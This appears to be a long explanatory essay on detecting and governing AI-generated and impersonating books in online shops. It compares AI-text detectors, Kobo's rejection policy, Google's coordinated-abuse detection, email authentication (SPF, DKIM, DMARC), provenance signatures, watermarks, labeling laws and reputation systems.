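Text length affects detectors most when items are short, such as reviews and book descriptions. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set a threshold for the detector Binoculars that was meant to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The same threshold flagged 29% of human texts of 10 tokens. A simple predictability score erred the other way, flagging only 1%. Separate thresholds for each length brought false positives back to 5%, but none of the study's three zero-shot detectors then caught 80% of generated text at any length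 up to 200 tokens. The study estimates that the predictability score would need about 1,100 tokens, or some 800 words, to catch 80%.

A book gives a detector plenty of text, but checking it piece by piece creates more chances for a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written chapters and its errors are independent, a rule that rejects any book with a flagged chapter would reject 26% of human-written 30-chapter novels. A rule that requires a quarter of the book to look generated would almost never reject one.

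A second detector helps less than one might hope. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on web pages and found that generated pages that are easy for one to recognize tend to be easy for the other, so both will often miss the same pages.

Non-native writers have reason to worry about detectors because they tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases, which makes their prose predictable. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average misclassified 61% of them as generated. The detectors made almost no such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Detectors have improved considerably since then, but *Style as a Confound* still treats writing style as a cause of false positives in non-native academic prose. Non-native authors also have the most to gain from letting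 a model correct their English, and Pangram flagged that kind of light editing in 64% to 80% of cases.

### Precision at the scale of a bookshop

Suppose that a shop receives 300,000 new titles a month and that a detector catches 95% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reimers and Waldfogel counted close to that many new titles a month on Amazon in late 2025. The share of generated titles is less certain. Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure for genre fiction is 20%, while a graph in The Economist, discussed by the Alliance of Independent Authors (ALLi), shows about 150,000 generated titles and 150,000 others a month.

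| Target | Share of titles | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 20% | 57,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 96% |
| Generated text | 50% | 142,500 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 99% |
| Impersonation | 1% | 2,850 | 150 | 2,970 | 49% |

Even at 96% precision, a detector would wrongly flag about 2,400 human-written books every month. The errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same writers, because a detector that wrongly flags one book is likely to flag the writer's next book too. Some authors would lose nearly everything they publish, while most would never notice a problem. Checking all 59,400 flagged titles by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 9,900 hours a month, which is full-time work for some 60 people.

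The last row optimistically assumes that a classifier can recognize impersonation as reliably as the best detectors recognize generated text. If the shop instead used the AI-text detector to look for impostors, it would flag the same 59,400 titles as in the first row. Even if every impostor had used a model, at most 2,850 of those titles, fewer than one in 20, would be impersonations.

### Why a perfect detector would not be enough

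Spam filters have an advantage over AI-text detectors because their training labels match their purpose. A user who clicks "report spam" is marking a message as unwelcome, and unwelcome messages are what the filter is supposed to remove. AI-text detectors learn from labels that record whether a person or an AI wrote the text, so even a perfect one would flag the books that Bill Johns sells openly and pass the copied, human-written text in the false biography of Sarah Kendzior.

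The harm from a flood of books comes from the number of titles, which a shop can count without reading any of them. Whether a book was generated could still be a fair proxy, because generated books are the ones that arrive faster than anyone can judge them. I find that a reasonable description of the flood, but a novelist who uses a model to write one book a year adds almost nothing to the flood. A detector would treat that novelist the same as a seller with 456 titles.

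The case for detectors is better when they help enforce rules that sellers have already agreed to. Amazon requires publishers to declare generated text, but not text they wrote themselves with a model's help. A detector could help find sellers who conceal generated text without anyone having to decide whether generated books are bad. However, the tests on lightly edited abstracts show that detectors fail to distinguish generated text from assisted text. A flag could therefore justify questioning the author or looking more closely at the account, but hardly concluding that the author lied.

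Amazon's *Content Guidelines* describe enforcement by machine learning, other automation and human reviewers, and allow publishers to appeal when Amazon removes a title. They don't give an error rate for any of these.

### Kobo's refusals

The Canadian e-book company Kobo refuses books that Amazon would accept with a declaration of AI use. Its self-publishing service, Kobo Writing Life, rejected 45% of the titles submitted in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026). The chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, put the number of rejected titles in the hundreds of thousands and said more than 80% of them were obviously AI-generated and very poor. Those books made up at least 36% of all submissions. The true share of AI-generated submissions could be higher or lower, because Kobo may have accepted some generated books and mistaken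 some human-written ones for generated.

In *Kobo rejeita centenas de milhares de livros* (Lopes, 2026), Tamblyn objects to the mass production of books with AI. He accepts that authors use AI to organize research, look for ideas and revise their text, and he argues that banning every use could shut out important books. Shops have always sold bad books, but each one used to take a person's time. One unknown publisher sent Kobo about a thousand titles, and the company concluded that the publisher was really three language models turning out books in series. CBC News, in an article that the forum member ownedbycats (2026) quoted at length, gave another example, a book of 10,000 apple pie recipes collected from across the internet.

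Kobo's written rule is stricter than its chief executive's position. Kobo Writing Life's *Why was my Book Rejected or Blocked* lists "wholly or partially AI generated" among the reasons a book may be unsatisfactory, along with "too short", "poorly translated" and "priced too high". In practice, Kobo judges books by their quality, because the detection software it evaluated regularly mistook human writing for machine writing and vice versa. It is also developing its own software to compare submissions with legitimate books, partly to catch pirated books reworded with AI, and it may review any account with more than 500 titles, according to Kobo Writing Life's help pages.

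Some of Kobo's rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote the book. Kobo no longer accepts summaries or study guides of other books. That rule would have kept out the "Summary of Joseph Cox's Dark Wire" without an AI detector, but it also keeps out study guides by honest teachers.

Judging quality changes who suffers from mistakes. A competent generated book, such as one of the "Blake Whiting" histories, has a good chance of passing, while a person's clumsy first novel may be rejected, though Kobo would probably have sold it five years ago. The test will also get weaker as models write better. Tamblyn told Il Sole 24 Ore that generated works are becoming harder to identify, especially when a person and a program wrote them together.

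Kobo has not published the number of submissions, a full breakdown of its reasons for refusing books, its method of deciding that a text is generated, or any error rate, so we don't know how many genuine books it refused. If we guess that it refused 200,000 books and was wrong about one in 50, it turned away 4,000 that it should have sold. In *Rakuten Kobo Took a ‘Book Community First’ Approach to AI*, Holloway raises the same worry on behalf of independent authors and says that genuine reviews disappear whenever Amazon cracks down on fake ones.

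Holloway's *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content* quotes Tamblyn as writing that, "best we could tell", most of the refused books were AI-generated. He described a choice within the company between putting readers first and putting the "book community" first. Kobo chose the community, and accepts that it will refuse some books readers might want so that authors can earn a living. James Daunt, who runs the American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, has a no-AI policy but would consider changing it if readers asked for generated books. The two men could agree on which books are generated and still sell different ones.

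Smaller institutions can ask authors whether they used AI. Coach House Books, a Canadian publisher, considers detection tools unreliable and asks its writers to be upfront about AI (McGrath, 2026, *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren’t AI-generated*). After readers accused a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, the organizers interviewed the authors and collected notes, drafts and dated earlier versions. This is much better evidence than a detector score, but no shop could collect it for hundreds of thousands of submissions.

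### Looking for the producer

Kobo's thousand-book publisher was easier to recognize than any one of its books would have been. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) states that finding coordinated fraud requires analysing the links between accounts as well as the text. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a Google system that does this for online video. Video spammers now generate a slightly different version of the same clip for every account, so a search for copies finds nothing.

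The system first groups accounts that probably have the same owner or run from the same script. It links them by technical traces and the timing of their activity, most of which Google keeps secret. A second program scores what the accounts publish. The system treats a group as suspect only if its accounts are closely linked and their content looks alike and synthetic.

The system then condenses each channel into a short text summary based on the wording of its titles and descriptions, how often it uploads and how soon it made its first upload. A version of Google's Gemini language model classifies the channel from that summary. Google fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters, so retraining the classifier when a new video generator appears takes little computation. The system acts automatically on clear cases and sends unclear ones to human reviewers.

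Google sets the threshold for automatic action high enough that 92% to 95% of the channels it flags are violations, but this means it misses some abuse. At 95% precision, the classifier caught 83% of violations on videos with synthetic narration and only 68% on sexual material. Automatic approval was weakest on shocking and gory videos that could reach children, where 28% of the channels it approved should not have passed.

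Mathur and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned. I would not read that as a false-positive rate, because they don't explain who could overturn a decision or how many owners asked. Google's research site lists the paper twice, with abstracts that do not match. One, by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), describes a system in use that removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months and saved about 83 hours of review. The other, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), describes a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false-positive rate below 0.05% and more than 1,100 hours saved every week. The full paper gives neither set of totals. If the first abstract is right, the average group had only 2.6 channels, so many groups were pairs, which could easily include the linked accounts of married couples.

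A related Google project, *The Synthetic Gap*, automates the investigation that follows. Separate AI agents examine how the channels in a group are related, when and where they act, and what they publish. Another agent combines the results.

A bookshop could look for producers in the same way. Amazon already holds publishers' tax and payment details and can see upload times, so it should be able to link accounts that a shopper would take for unrelated authors. The children's books that Indicator found, with their prolific authors and synthetic portraits, seem like a good place to start.

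But honest publishing is often coordinated too. Romance writers run several pen names, small presses publish many authors from one office, and a formatting service may prepare files for hundreds of customers. Google's system deals with this by requiring suspicious content as well as linked accounts, though its designers admit that the definition of such content tends to drift. A bookshop would still have to decide what its publishers may not do. Looking for linked accounts would also miss an impostor who opens one account to sell one book under someone else's name, because there is no group to find.

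## Proving who sent or made something

When an impostor has one account and one book, a shop can check little besides the name on the cover. Email used to have the same weakness, because anyone could type any address into the "From" line. Three linked standards now let the receiving server check the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

### One email, three checks

Suppose a small publisher, Quill Press, sends a newsletter from news@quillpress.example to a reader who uses Gmail. Gmail's checks on who sent it rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, where only the person who controls a domain can publish entries for it.

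The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the machine that delivers the message. Quill Press publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server delivers a message, it gives Gmail a return address for undeliverable mail, which the reader normally doesn't see. Gmail looks up the list for that address's domain and checks whether the server is on it.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message itself. Quill Press's server signs the text and the main headers with a secret key, then attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. Gmail fetches the matching public key from DNS to check the signature. If anyone has changed the signed text on the way, the check fails.

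Neither check involves the "From" line. A spammer who owns pills.example can list a server there, sign with a key published there, pass both checks and still write news@quillpress.example as the sender. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match a domain that passed either check. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the current version on 20 May 2026 (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026).

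| Check | Domain that Gmail looks up | Publisher's newsletter | Spammer's forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | The one in the return address | Pass for quillpress.example | Pass for pills.example |
| DKIM | The one named in the signature | Pass for quillpress.example | Pass for pills.example |
| DMARC | The one in the "From" line | Pass, because the domains match | Fail, because neither pass matches |

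One matching pass is enough, and most domain owners count any domain of the same organization, such as mail.quillpress.example, as a match.

The DMARC entry also tells receivers what the domain's owner wants done with messages that fail its check. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks them as suspicious, and "reject" means that the owner considers them forged. These are only requests. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the text of the standard, forbids receivers to refuse a message solely because the owner chose "reject". A receiver with no other evidence should treat the message as if the owner had chosen "quarantine". Receivers also send domain owners regular summaries of the mail that uses their domain, so Quill Press can discover forgers and systems of its own that it had forgotten were sending mail.

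### Why forwarding breaks the checks

Many people keep an address at their old university that forwards mail to their current inbox. When the newsletter is forwarded this way, the university's server delivers it to Gmail, and SPF fails because that server is not on Quill Press's list. DKIM usually still passes because the text has not changed, so Herr and Levine tell owners who choose "reject" never to rely on SPF alone.

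Mailing lists cause more trouble. If an editor at Quill Press posts to a discussion list, the list's software often adds a footer or a subject tag, which breaks the signature. The list's server can pass SPF, but only for the list's own domain. The genuine message then fails DMARC, just as a forgery would. If receivers refuse it, the list's software may treat their users' mailboxes as nonexistent and unsubscribe them.

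List operators have worked around this for about ten years by rewriting the sender's address, so a standard meant to protect the "From" line has led honest operators to alter it. In Herr and Levine's example, bob@example.com becomes bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. A proposed remedy, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), lets each forwarder record and sign the results of its checks. Google wants ARC headers on forwarded mail, but Herr and Levine report that no such method is in wide use. A receiver would also have to trust the forwarder to report those results honestly.

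### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

For years these checks were optional, and many legitimate companies skipped them, so receivers could not block unauthenticated mail without blocking those companies too. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) announced that, starting in February 2024, Gmail would require the checks from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo backed the plan with similar rules.

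Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender must set up both SPF and DKIM, at least one of which must match the "From" line, and publish a DMARC entry, for which a policy of "none" is enough. Marketing messages need a one-click way to unsubscribe. Senders should also keep the share of messages recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. A domain that reaches 5,000 messages once is permanently a bulk sender. Google introduced penalties gradually and stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

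Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, and it got Google's numbers from Forbes. If both figures describe the same comparison, the yearly total fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion, which is still roughly 390 million a day.

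Google's figures count unauthenticated messages, so they do not show how much less spam people received. Part of the fall in unauthenticated mail must come from honest companies publishing their records, since Valimail counted 2.5 million domains adding authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. This is still useful, because every honest sender who complies makes it safer to refuse mail from senders who do not.

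### What a pass is worth

Predictably, many domains went no further than the minimum of "none". Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found DMARC entries on 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Only 46.9% of those entries included a request to quarantine or reject every message that failed, and the share had fallen slightly in a month. The most common entry contained only the version number and "none", without even an address for reports. Together with a nearly identical version, it made up about a fifth of all entries.

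Some of the other 53.1% may be following the standard, which advises owners to start with "none" for at least a month and discourages "reject" for domains whose users post to mailing lists. But owners learn nothing from waiting unless they receive reports.

Spammers can also comply with the rules. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives monthly figures from Cloudflare, an internet company that scans mail for its customers. In April 2026, 15.84% of scanned mail was malicious and 89.22% passed DMARC. Even if the 10.78% that did not pass was all malicious, at least 5.06% of scanned mail was malicious and passed. That is about a third of the malicious mail, and the real share is probably higher because some legitimate mail fails too. In months with less malicious mail, this calculation gives a lower minimum or none at all.

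Authenticated mail can also go missing. For *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, a paper for the 2026 MADWeb security workshop, Hager and Petrlic sent 109,649 identical, correctly authenticated messages to Microsoft and Google accounts over four months. Google's accounts had no problems. At Microsoft, 8% to 9% of messages signed with 2,048-bit keys, the usual size today, failed the DKIM check when the sender's domain used Amazon's DNS service, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% when it used Cloudflare's.

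The researchers traced the problem to the size of the DNS answers. Amazon's answers include extra information that pushes the reply containing the key past 512 bytes, the old limit for a simple reply, and one of Microsoft's DNS servers did not support the extension for longer replies. Shorter keys, which are less secure, caused no errors. A message that fails the DKIM check can still get through if SPF passes and matches, so fewer than 8% to 9% may have been lost. Still, a sender could follow every rule and lose mail because of a fault in somebody else's server, with no explanation in the reports.

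DMARC was not meant to show that a sender is honest. Herr and Levine state that a pass does not indicate the value of the message or the character of the domain's owner. The standard does not cover lookalike domains or the display name, the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address. A scammer can register qui11press.example, with two ones in place of the l's, and pass every check.

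Authentication lets a receiver hold a domain responsible for the mail that passes. Before authentication, a provider that punished quillpress.example for spam might have been punishing the victim of a forger. Now the provider can ignore forged messages and base the domain's reputation on the authenticated ones.

### Signed files

A book or picture passes through many hands after it leaves its maker, so evidence of its origin has to travel with it or be kept in a record that others can consult. Evidence of who or what made a piece of content, and how it changed, is called its provenance.

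The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded by companies including Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or program that supports the standard attaches a list of statements to the file, such as the time, the device and whether an AI model made the image. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the statements and hash together. Anyone can recalculate the hash, check the signature and see whether the signer's certificate comes from a trusted issuer. Programs that later edit the file can add their own signed records of each edit.

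Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, which contains only the picture, and many websites drop attached data when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any indication that it was not real, and it did so in the video's description. The same month, Indicator reported that five platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of its 516 test posts, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is real.

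Forging a valid record is harder but possible. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken. A simpler method is to use a genuine signing camera to photograph a fake image displayed on a screen. The resulting record is accurate, because the camera did take that photograph.

C2PA connects a file to a signer, but the signer need not be the person named on the work. DKIM would have the same limit without DMARC. For books, the signature would also stop matching when Amazon converts the manuscript into its Kindle format, unless Amazon checked the signature on arrival and signed the converted file. Copying the text into a new document removes the signature.

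### Watermarks in text

A watermark is in the content itself. In one well-known method for text, a secret key and the preceding words divide the model's vocabulary at random into green and red halves before each choice, and the program nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, *G*, among the *n* tokens of the text and calculates

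*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n* ÷ 2)

Ordinary text should be about half green. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. If someone rewrites the passage until only 110 are green, *z* falls to 1.4, and ordinary text would reach that count about 9% of the time.

Books are much easier to check because they are long. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, *z* is 6.3 if just 51% of the tokens are green, so light editing would not hide the watermark. Checking for a watermark would also wrongly flag far fewer human writers than a detector that judges style, because plain vocabulary has no connection to a secret key.

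But sellers can avoid watermarks by having a second, unmarked model rewrite every sentence, or by running a downloadable model with watermarking switched off. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but not released it, partly because translation or rewording defeats it and partly because it might stigmatize non-native speakers who use AI to write. Google does watermark text from its Gemini models. Each company holds its own key, so a bookshop would need help from every company whose models its sellers use to check for watermarks.

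Watermarks can also incriminate innocent people. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker could spend less than $50 querying a model to learn its watermark's pattern, and then imitate it in other text. Someone who wanted a rival's book removed could post a watermarked copy of a passage elsewhere and claim that it came first, even though they couldn't change the rival's file.

### Declarations and certificates

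Asking authors whether they used AI takes less work. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes how a small book site does this. Authors who used AI tick a box and select what they used it for, such as cover art, writing, editing or translation. Readers see an "AI disclosed" label and can open the list of uses, which carries a note that nobody has verified it. The categories help because a reader who objects to a generated plot may not mind generated cover art.

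Dishonest authors can leave an AI-disclosure box unticked, while honest authors are penalized for ticking it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI. Suppose a label costs a book a share *L* of its income, and a seller who conceals AI use has a probability *q* of losing all of that income. Concealing is more profitable whenever *q* is less than *L*. If the label costs 20% of sales, the shop would have to catch one concealer in five for disclosure to be equally profitable. Closing the seller's whole account would increase the penalty, but by less for someone who can easily open another.

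A few sellers advertise their AI use. *Advertising with AI* examines fiction on Amazon that lists ChatGPT as an author, and finds that the descriptions most often give ChatGPT sole credit, although a person helped make the book. Novelty can sell a few such books, but it will hardly help once there are many.

Certificates let authors vouch that they did not use AI to write, rather than declare that they did. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched its Human Authored mark in 2025. Authors register a title, promise that a person wrote it and receive a seal that readers can look up. According to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), the union's almost 3,000 members can now use the mark too. The mark permits AI help with tasks such as research and outlining.

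The certificate relies on the author's word, but the Guild owns the mark and can take legal action against people who misuse it. An anonymous seller can still paste a copy of the seal onto a cover, and few shoppers will look up its number. Email servers do their lookup automatically for every message, and a shop could likewise check seals against the Guild's list before displaying them.

Even when certificates are honest, it is unclear how much AI help a "human-made" book can have. A novelist who had a model write the outline may qualify, while one who wrote a first draft and had a model rephrase a chapter may not. Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Lynch (2026) reports in *The detection wars* that Orna Ross, who directs the Alliance of Independent Authors, also thinks certifying books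 as human-made is relatively unimportant. The contract seems the better tool for a traditional publisher, which knows its authors and can withhold payment from them. A self-publishing shop doesn't know its authors and can rely only on the terms they accepted when opening an account.

### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now have labeling laws, but these cover books unevenly. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to make their output, including text, detectable by machine as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. This requirement includes a few months' grace for generators already on the market and an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing.

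Publishers of generated text have a narrower duty. They must disclose that the text was generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule doesn't cover a generated romance novel, and the seller of a generated biography of a politician could avoid it by claiming to have checked the text.

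California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day, requires the largest generators to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. It could therefore apply to a generated novel's cover but not to its text. From January 2027, large social networks, messaging services and search engines must also preserve provenance data and show it to users. These categories do not include bookshops.

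China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest. They cover text and require both visible and hidden labels. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when an item is AI-generated. If the label is missing but a platform detects signs of generation, it must mark the item as suspected AI-generated. This closes the loophole of deleting the label, but it also gives legal force to the mistakes of AI-text detectors.

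### Amazon's private declaration

KDP publishers must declare AI-generated text, images and translations when they publish a new book or republish an edited one. Amazon counts content as generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", but exempts text that a model only polished. An author who spent a year rewriting a generated draft would therefore have to declare it, while one who had a model rework every sentence of their own draft might not.

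Entangled Text compared 94 archived copies of Amazon's KDP guidelines with the live page and found that the AI section has not changed since 20 September 2023. The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* quotes the same wording from the rule's introduction. Writeo's *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now*, a post on a company blog, says stricter enforcement began in April 2026. Amazon could have tightened enforcement without changing the rule. It has not said how many publishers declare AI use or how many it has caught concealing it.

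Shoppers never see what publishers declare to Amazon about AI use. Some publishers of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied may therefore have told Amazon they used AI, although none told readers.

Keeping AI declarations private gives publishers less reason to lie, since an honest answer won't reduce their sales. Amazon therefore learns more about what it sells, and could use that information to estimate how much AI-generated content it receives or decide which accounts to examine. But readers benefit only if Amazon acts on it. Making the declarations public would inform readers but might lead publishers to stop declaring. Amazon could test this in one category by comparing the rate of declarations before and after the change.

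### Nobody owns an author's name

Strangers put Jane Friedman's name on their books, and a declaration of AI use would not have helped her. Email can deal with this kind of impersonation because a registry guarantees that each domain, such as quillpress.example, has only one owner at a time. That owner can publish instructions that every receiver can find.

Personal names have no such registry. Two novelists called David Smith have an equal right to sell books under that name. Many authors use pen names to protect their jobs or families, or to keep their children's books apart from their thrillers. Coral Hart used 21 pen names for the novels she produced in a year. A shop that accepted only the account holder's name would block the long-established and legitimate use of pen names.

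A trademark is the closest an author can come to owning a name, which is why Amazon asked Friedman for one. But the American trademark office generally won't register an author's name that has appeared on only one work, and an application costs hundreds of dollars and takes months. Kara Swisher got faster results by emailing Amazon's chief executive, but most authors don't have that option, as Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024) points out.

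Libraries and publishers already use ISNI, an international system that gives each contributor a separate number, so a catalogue could distinguish two authors named David Smith. But ISNI does not prove that the person uploading a manuscript is either of them.

### What a verified-name scheme would need

A bookshop could borrow much of DMARC's design. It would first need to separate names from identities, so that several David Smiths could each have their own page and catalogue. It would then need evidence that an account may publish as a particular David Smith. Government documents could provide some of this evidence, although they prove legal names, not pen names. A publisher could vouch for its authors. Authors with websites could list their shop accounts there, and the shop could check the list automatically, much as a mail server checks SPF records.

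For pen names, the shop could keep the account holder's legal name secret and confirm only that the person behind this book also published the earlier ones under the same name. Readers would then know whether they are getting the same writer again, which is what they most need to know about a pen name. The shop would have to allow for ghostwriters, estates and publishers acting for an author, just as a company can authorize an outside firm to send its newsletters.

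The shop must also decide what to do when the check fails. Refusing the title would punish people who share a name with a celebrity, so a temporary hold while staff check the title seems better. Suppose 300,000 titles arrive each month and 5% of them (a guess) carry an established author's name without a link to that author's account. Checking those 15,000 titles at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff. A shop could reduce the work by starting with names that attract many searches.

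Copying DMARC's reports would take even less work. The shop could email established authors whenever a new book appeared under their name from an unfamiliar account, and let them object before it went on sale. An alert would have warned Friedman in time, but Amazon would still have had to accept some proof other than a trademark.

The scheme would have the same blind spots as DMARC. "Joana Stern" is like a lookalike domain, and a shop would have to check for similar spellings as well as exact names to find her. "The Biography of Kashmir Hill" used a real name in the title, which a check on the author field would miss. "Blake Whiting" would pass because no real author had a claim to the name. Verification could still tie all 13 of Whiting's books to one account, so that the false stories in their introductions would count against any later book under that name.

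## Sender and seller reputation

Once a message passes the DMARC check, a mail provider knows which domain to hold responsible for it, but still has to decide whether to trust that domain. The provider decides largely by reputation, a record of the sender's past behaviour.

### From network addresses to domains

The oldest reputation systems track IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. A blocklist operator collects the addresses of machines that send spam, and other people's mail servers check each sender against the list before they accept a message. To check 192.0.2.44, a server looks up 44.2.0.192.blocklist.example in DNS, and any answer means the address is on the list.

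Operators catch many spammers with trap addresses, email addresses that no person uses. Anyone who writes to one has probably guessed it, bought it or copied it from a web page, although an honest company with a very old mailing list can also hit a trap that used to be somebody's real address. Validity, which runs a scoring service called Sender Score, names three main signals, which are trap hits, the complaint rate and the share of a sender's messages that go to nonexistent users. Volume also matters, because a machine that sends ten messages a day for a year and then 50,000 in an afternoon has probably caught a virus.

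IP addresses proved a poor basis for reputation scores. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) points out that several organizations can share an address, so one spammer damages the others' record, and that an organization leaves its record behind when it changes internet provider. It also cites research in which two or more blocklists together identified only half of all spam. Rented cloud servers made address reputation even less reliable, because an address can pass from one customer to the next within hours. *EC2 and GAE means end of ip address reputation industry?* (Gibbard, 2008) quotes the internet engineer Paul Vixie, who thought Amazon's rental service might have ended address reputation, which had survived Hotmail and Gmail. The newer address system, IPv6, commonly gives a single customer 2⁶⁴ addresses, enough to use a new one for every message. By 2022, according to Spamhaus' *How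 does email reputation work?*, address reputation mattered less than the reputation of domains and content.

### Gmail's score

Google's engineers had started judging senders by domain much earlier. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail used SPF and DomainKeys, the predecessor of DKIM, to identify the domain behind each message. If a domain had published no list of its servers, Gmail guessed which machines belonged to it. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of Taylor's paper, reports that Gmail could identify the sender of 74% of legitimate mail this way, but of only about 40% of spam.

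Each domain then got a score from 0 to 100. In outline,

reputation = 100 × *N* ÷ (*N* + *S*)

where *S* is the number of the domain's past messages that counted as spam and *N* the number that did not. Both counts combined the filter's own verdicts with users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam". Suppose a domain has sent 1,000 messages and the filter put 30 of them in the spam folder. Users rescue 20 of those and report 40 others. If each click simply replaces the filter's verdict, *S* is 50 and the domain scores 95.

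By Metro's rough cut-offs, Gmail treated all mail from domains scoring below about 5 as spam, delivered all mail from domains scoring above about 80, and sent the rest to a statistical filter. A user's own marks on a sender overrode the score and the filter for that user. Few domains fell in the middle. *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, by Gmail's creator (Buchheit, 2007), quotes Taylor's finding that spammy domains cluster around zero and others between 90 and 100, with some legitimate but careless bulk senders between the two groups. Buchheit was arguing against internet providers that planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. The auction site eBay scored 98.2 on signed mail, enough for automatic delivery, and got this for free by sending mail that people wanted.

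A low score partly confirms itself, because the domain's mail goes to the spam folder, where every message counts as more spam until a user moves it out. Taylor trusted users to do this when they disagreed with the filter, but a year later Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen conceded in *The War Against Spam* that many users hardly ever look in the spam folder. They also warned that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless system will treat the other recipients' silence as evidence that it is legitimate.

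Brandon Long of Google wrote in the mailing-list thread *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019) that Taylor would still recognize the system, although it had become faster and kept reputations on many more features. Google now also gives bulk senders one number to watch, the complaint rate, which it calculates daily. A sender whose rate goes above 0.3% loses access to help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that limit for seven days in a row. A company that sends 5,000 messages a day reaches the limit with 15 complaints. The limit can be so low because most people who dislike a message delete it without complaining, so a few complaints indicate many annoyed recipients.

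A company cannot easily stop a bad reputation from affecting its other mail. Google adds up the volume from all of a domain's subdomains, and *Domain Reputation*, by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, explains that Gmail also links separate domains that belong to the same sender. Aggressive advertising from one domain can therefore harm delivery of receipts the company sends from another.

### Why honest newcomers pay

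A bad record deters only people who cannot get rid of it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can drop a bad record by taking a new name. Strangers meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses whether to deal honestly or cheat. The table gives the points a player earns.

| | The other player is honest | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
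| You are honest | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see what players have done under each name. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives.

If names are permanent, everyone can be honest. A player who cheats gains one point by scoring 2 instead of 1, but the next partner sees the record and cheats in return, so the cheater then loses two points by scoring −1 instead of 1. As long as most players expect to stay for another round, cheating isn't worthwhile.

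If players can change names freely, cheats can escape the punishment. A cheat gets 2 points, takes a new name and meets another partner who trusts newcomers. Repeating this earns 2 points a round while honest players earn 1, so everybody has a reason to cheat and the trust collapses. Established players must therefore treat newcomers worse than they treat each other, by enough to cancel the gain from cheating and changing names.

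Suppose that 10% of the players are new in any round. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is a system of dues, in which newcomers deal honestly and established players sometimes cheat them without any harm to their own records. If *a* is the share of new players, then in a large group with very few mistakes the lowest frequency of cheating that works is

1 ÷ [(1 − *a*) × (2 − *a*)]

With *a* at 0.1, this is about 58%. A newcomer then loses an average of 0.05 points in the first round, while an established player earns 1.06. A player who cheats and returns under a new name has a 90% chance of still being in the game to lose the difference of 1.11 points, so the expected loss is one point, equal to the gain from cheating.

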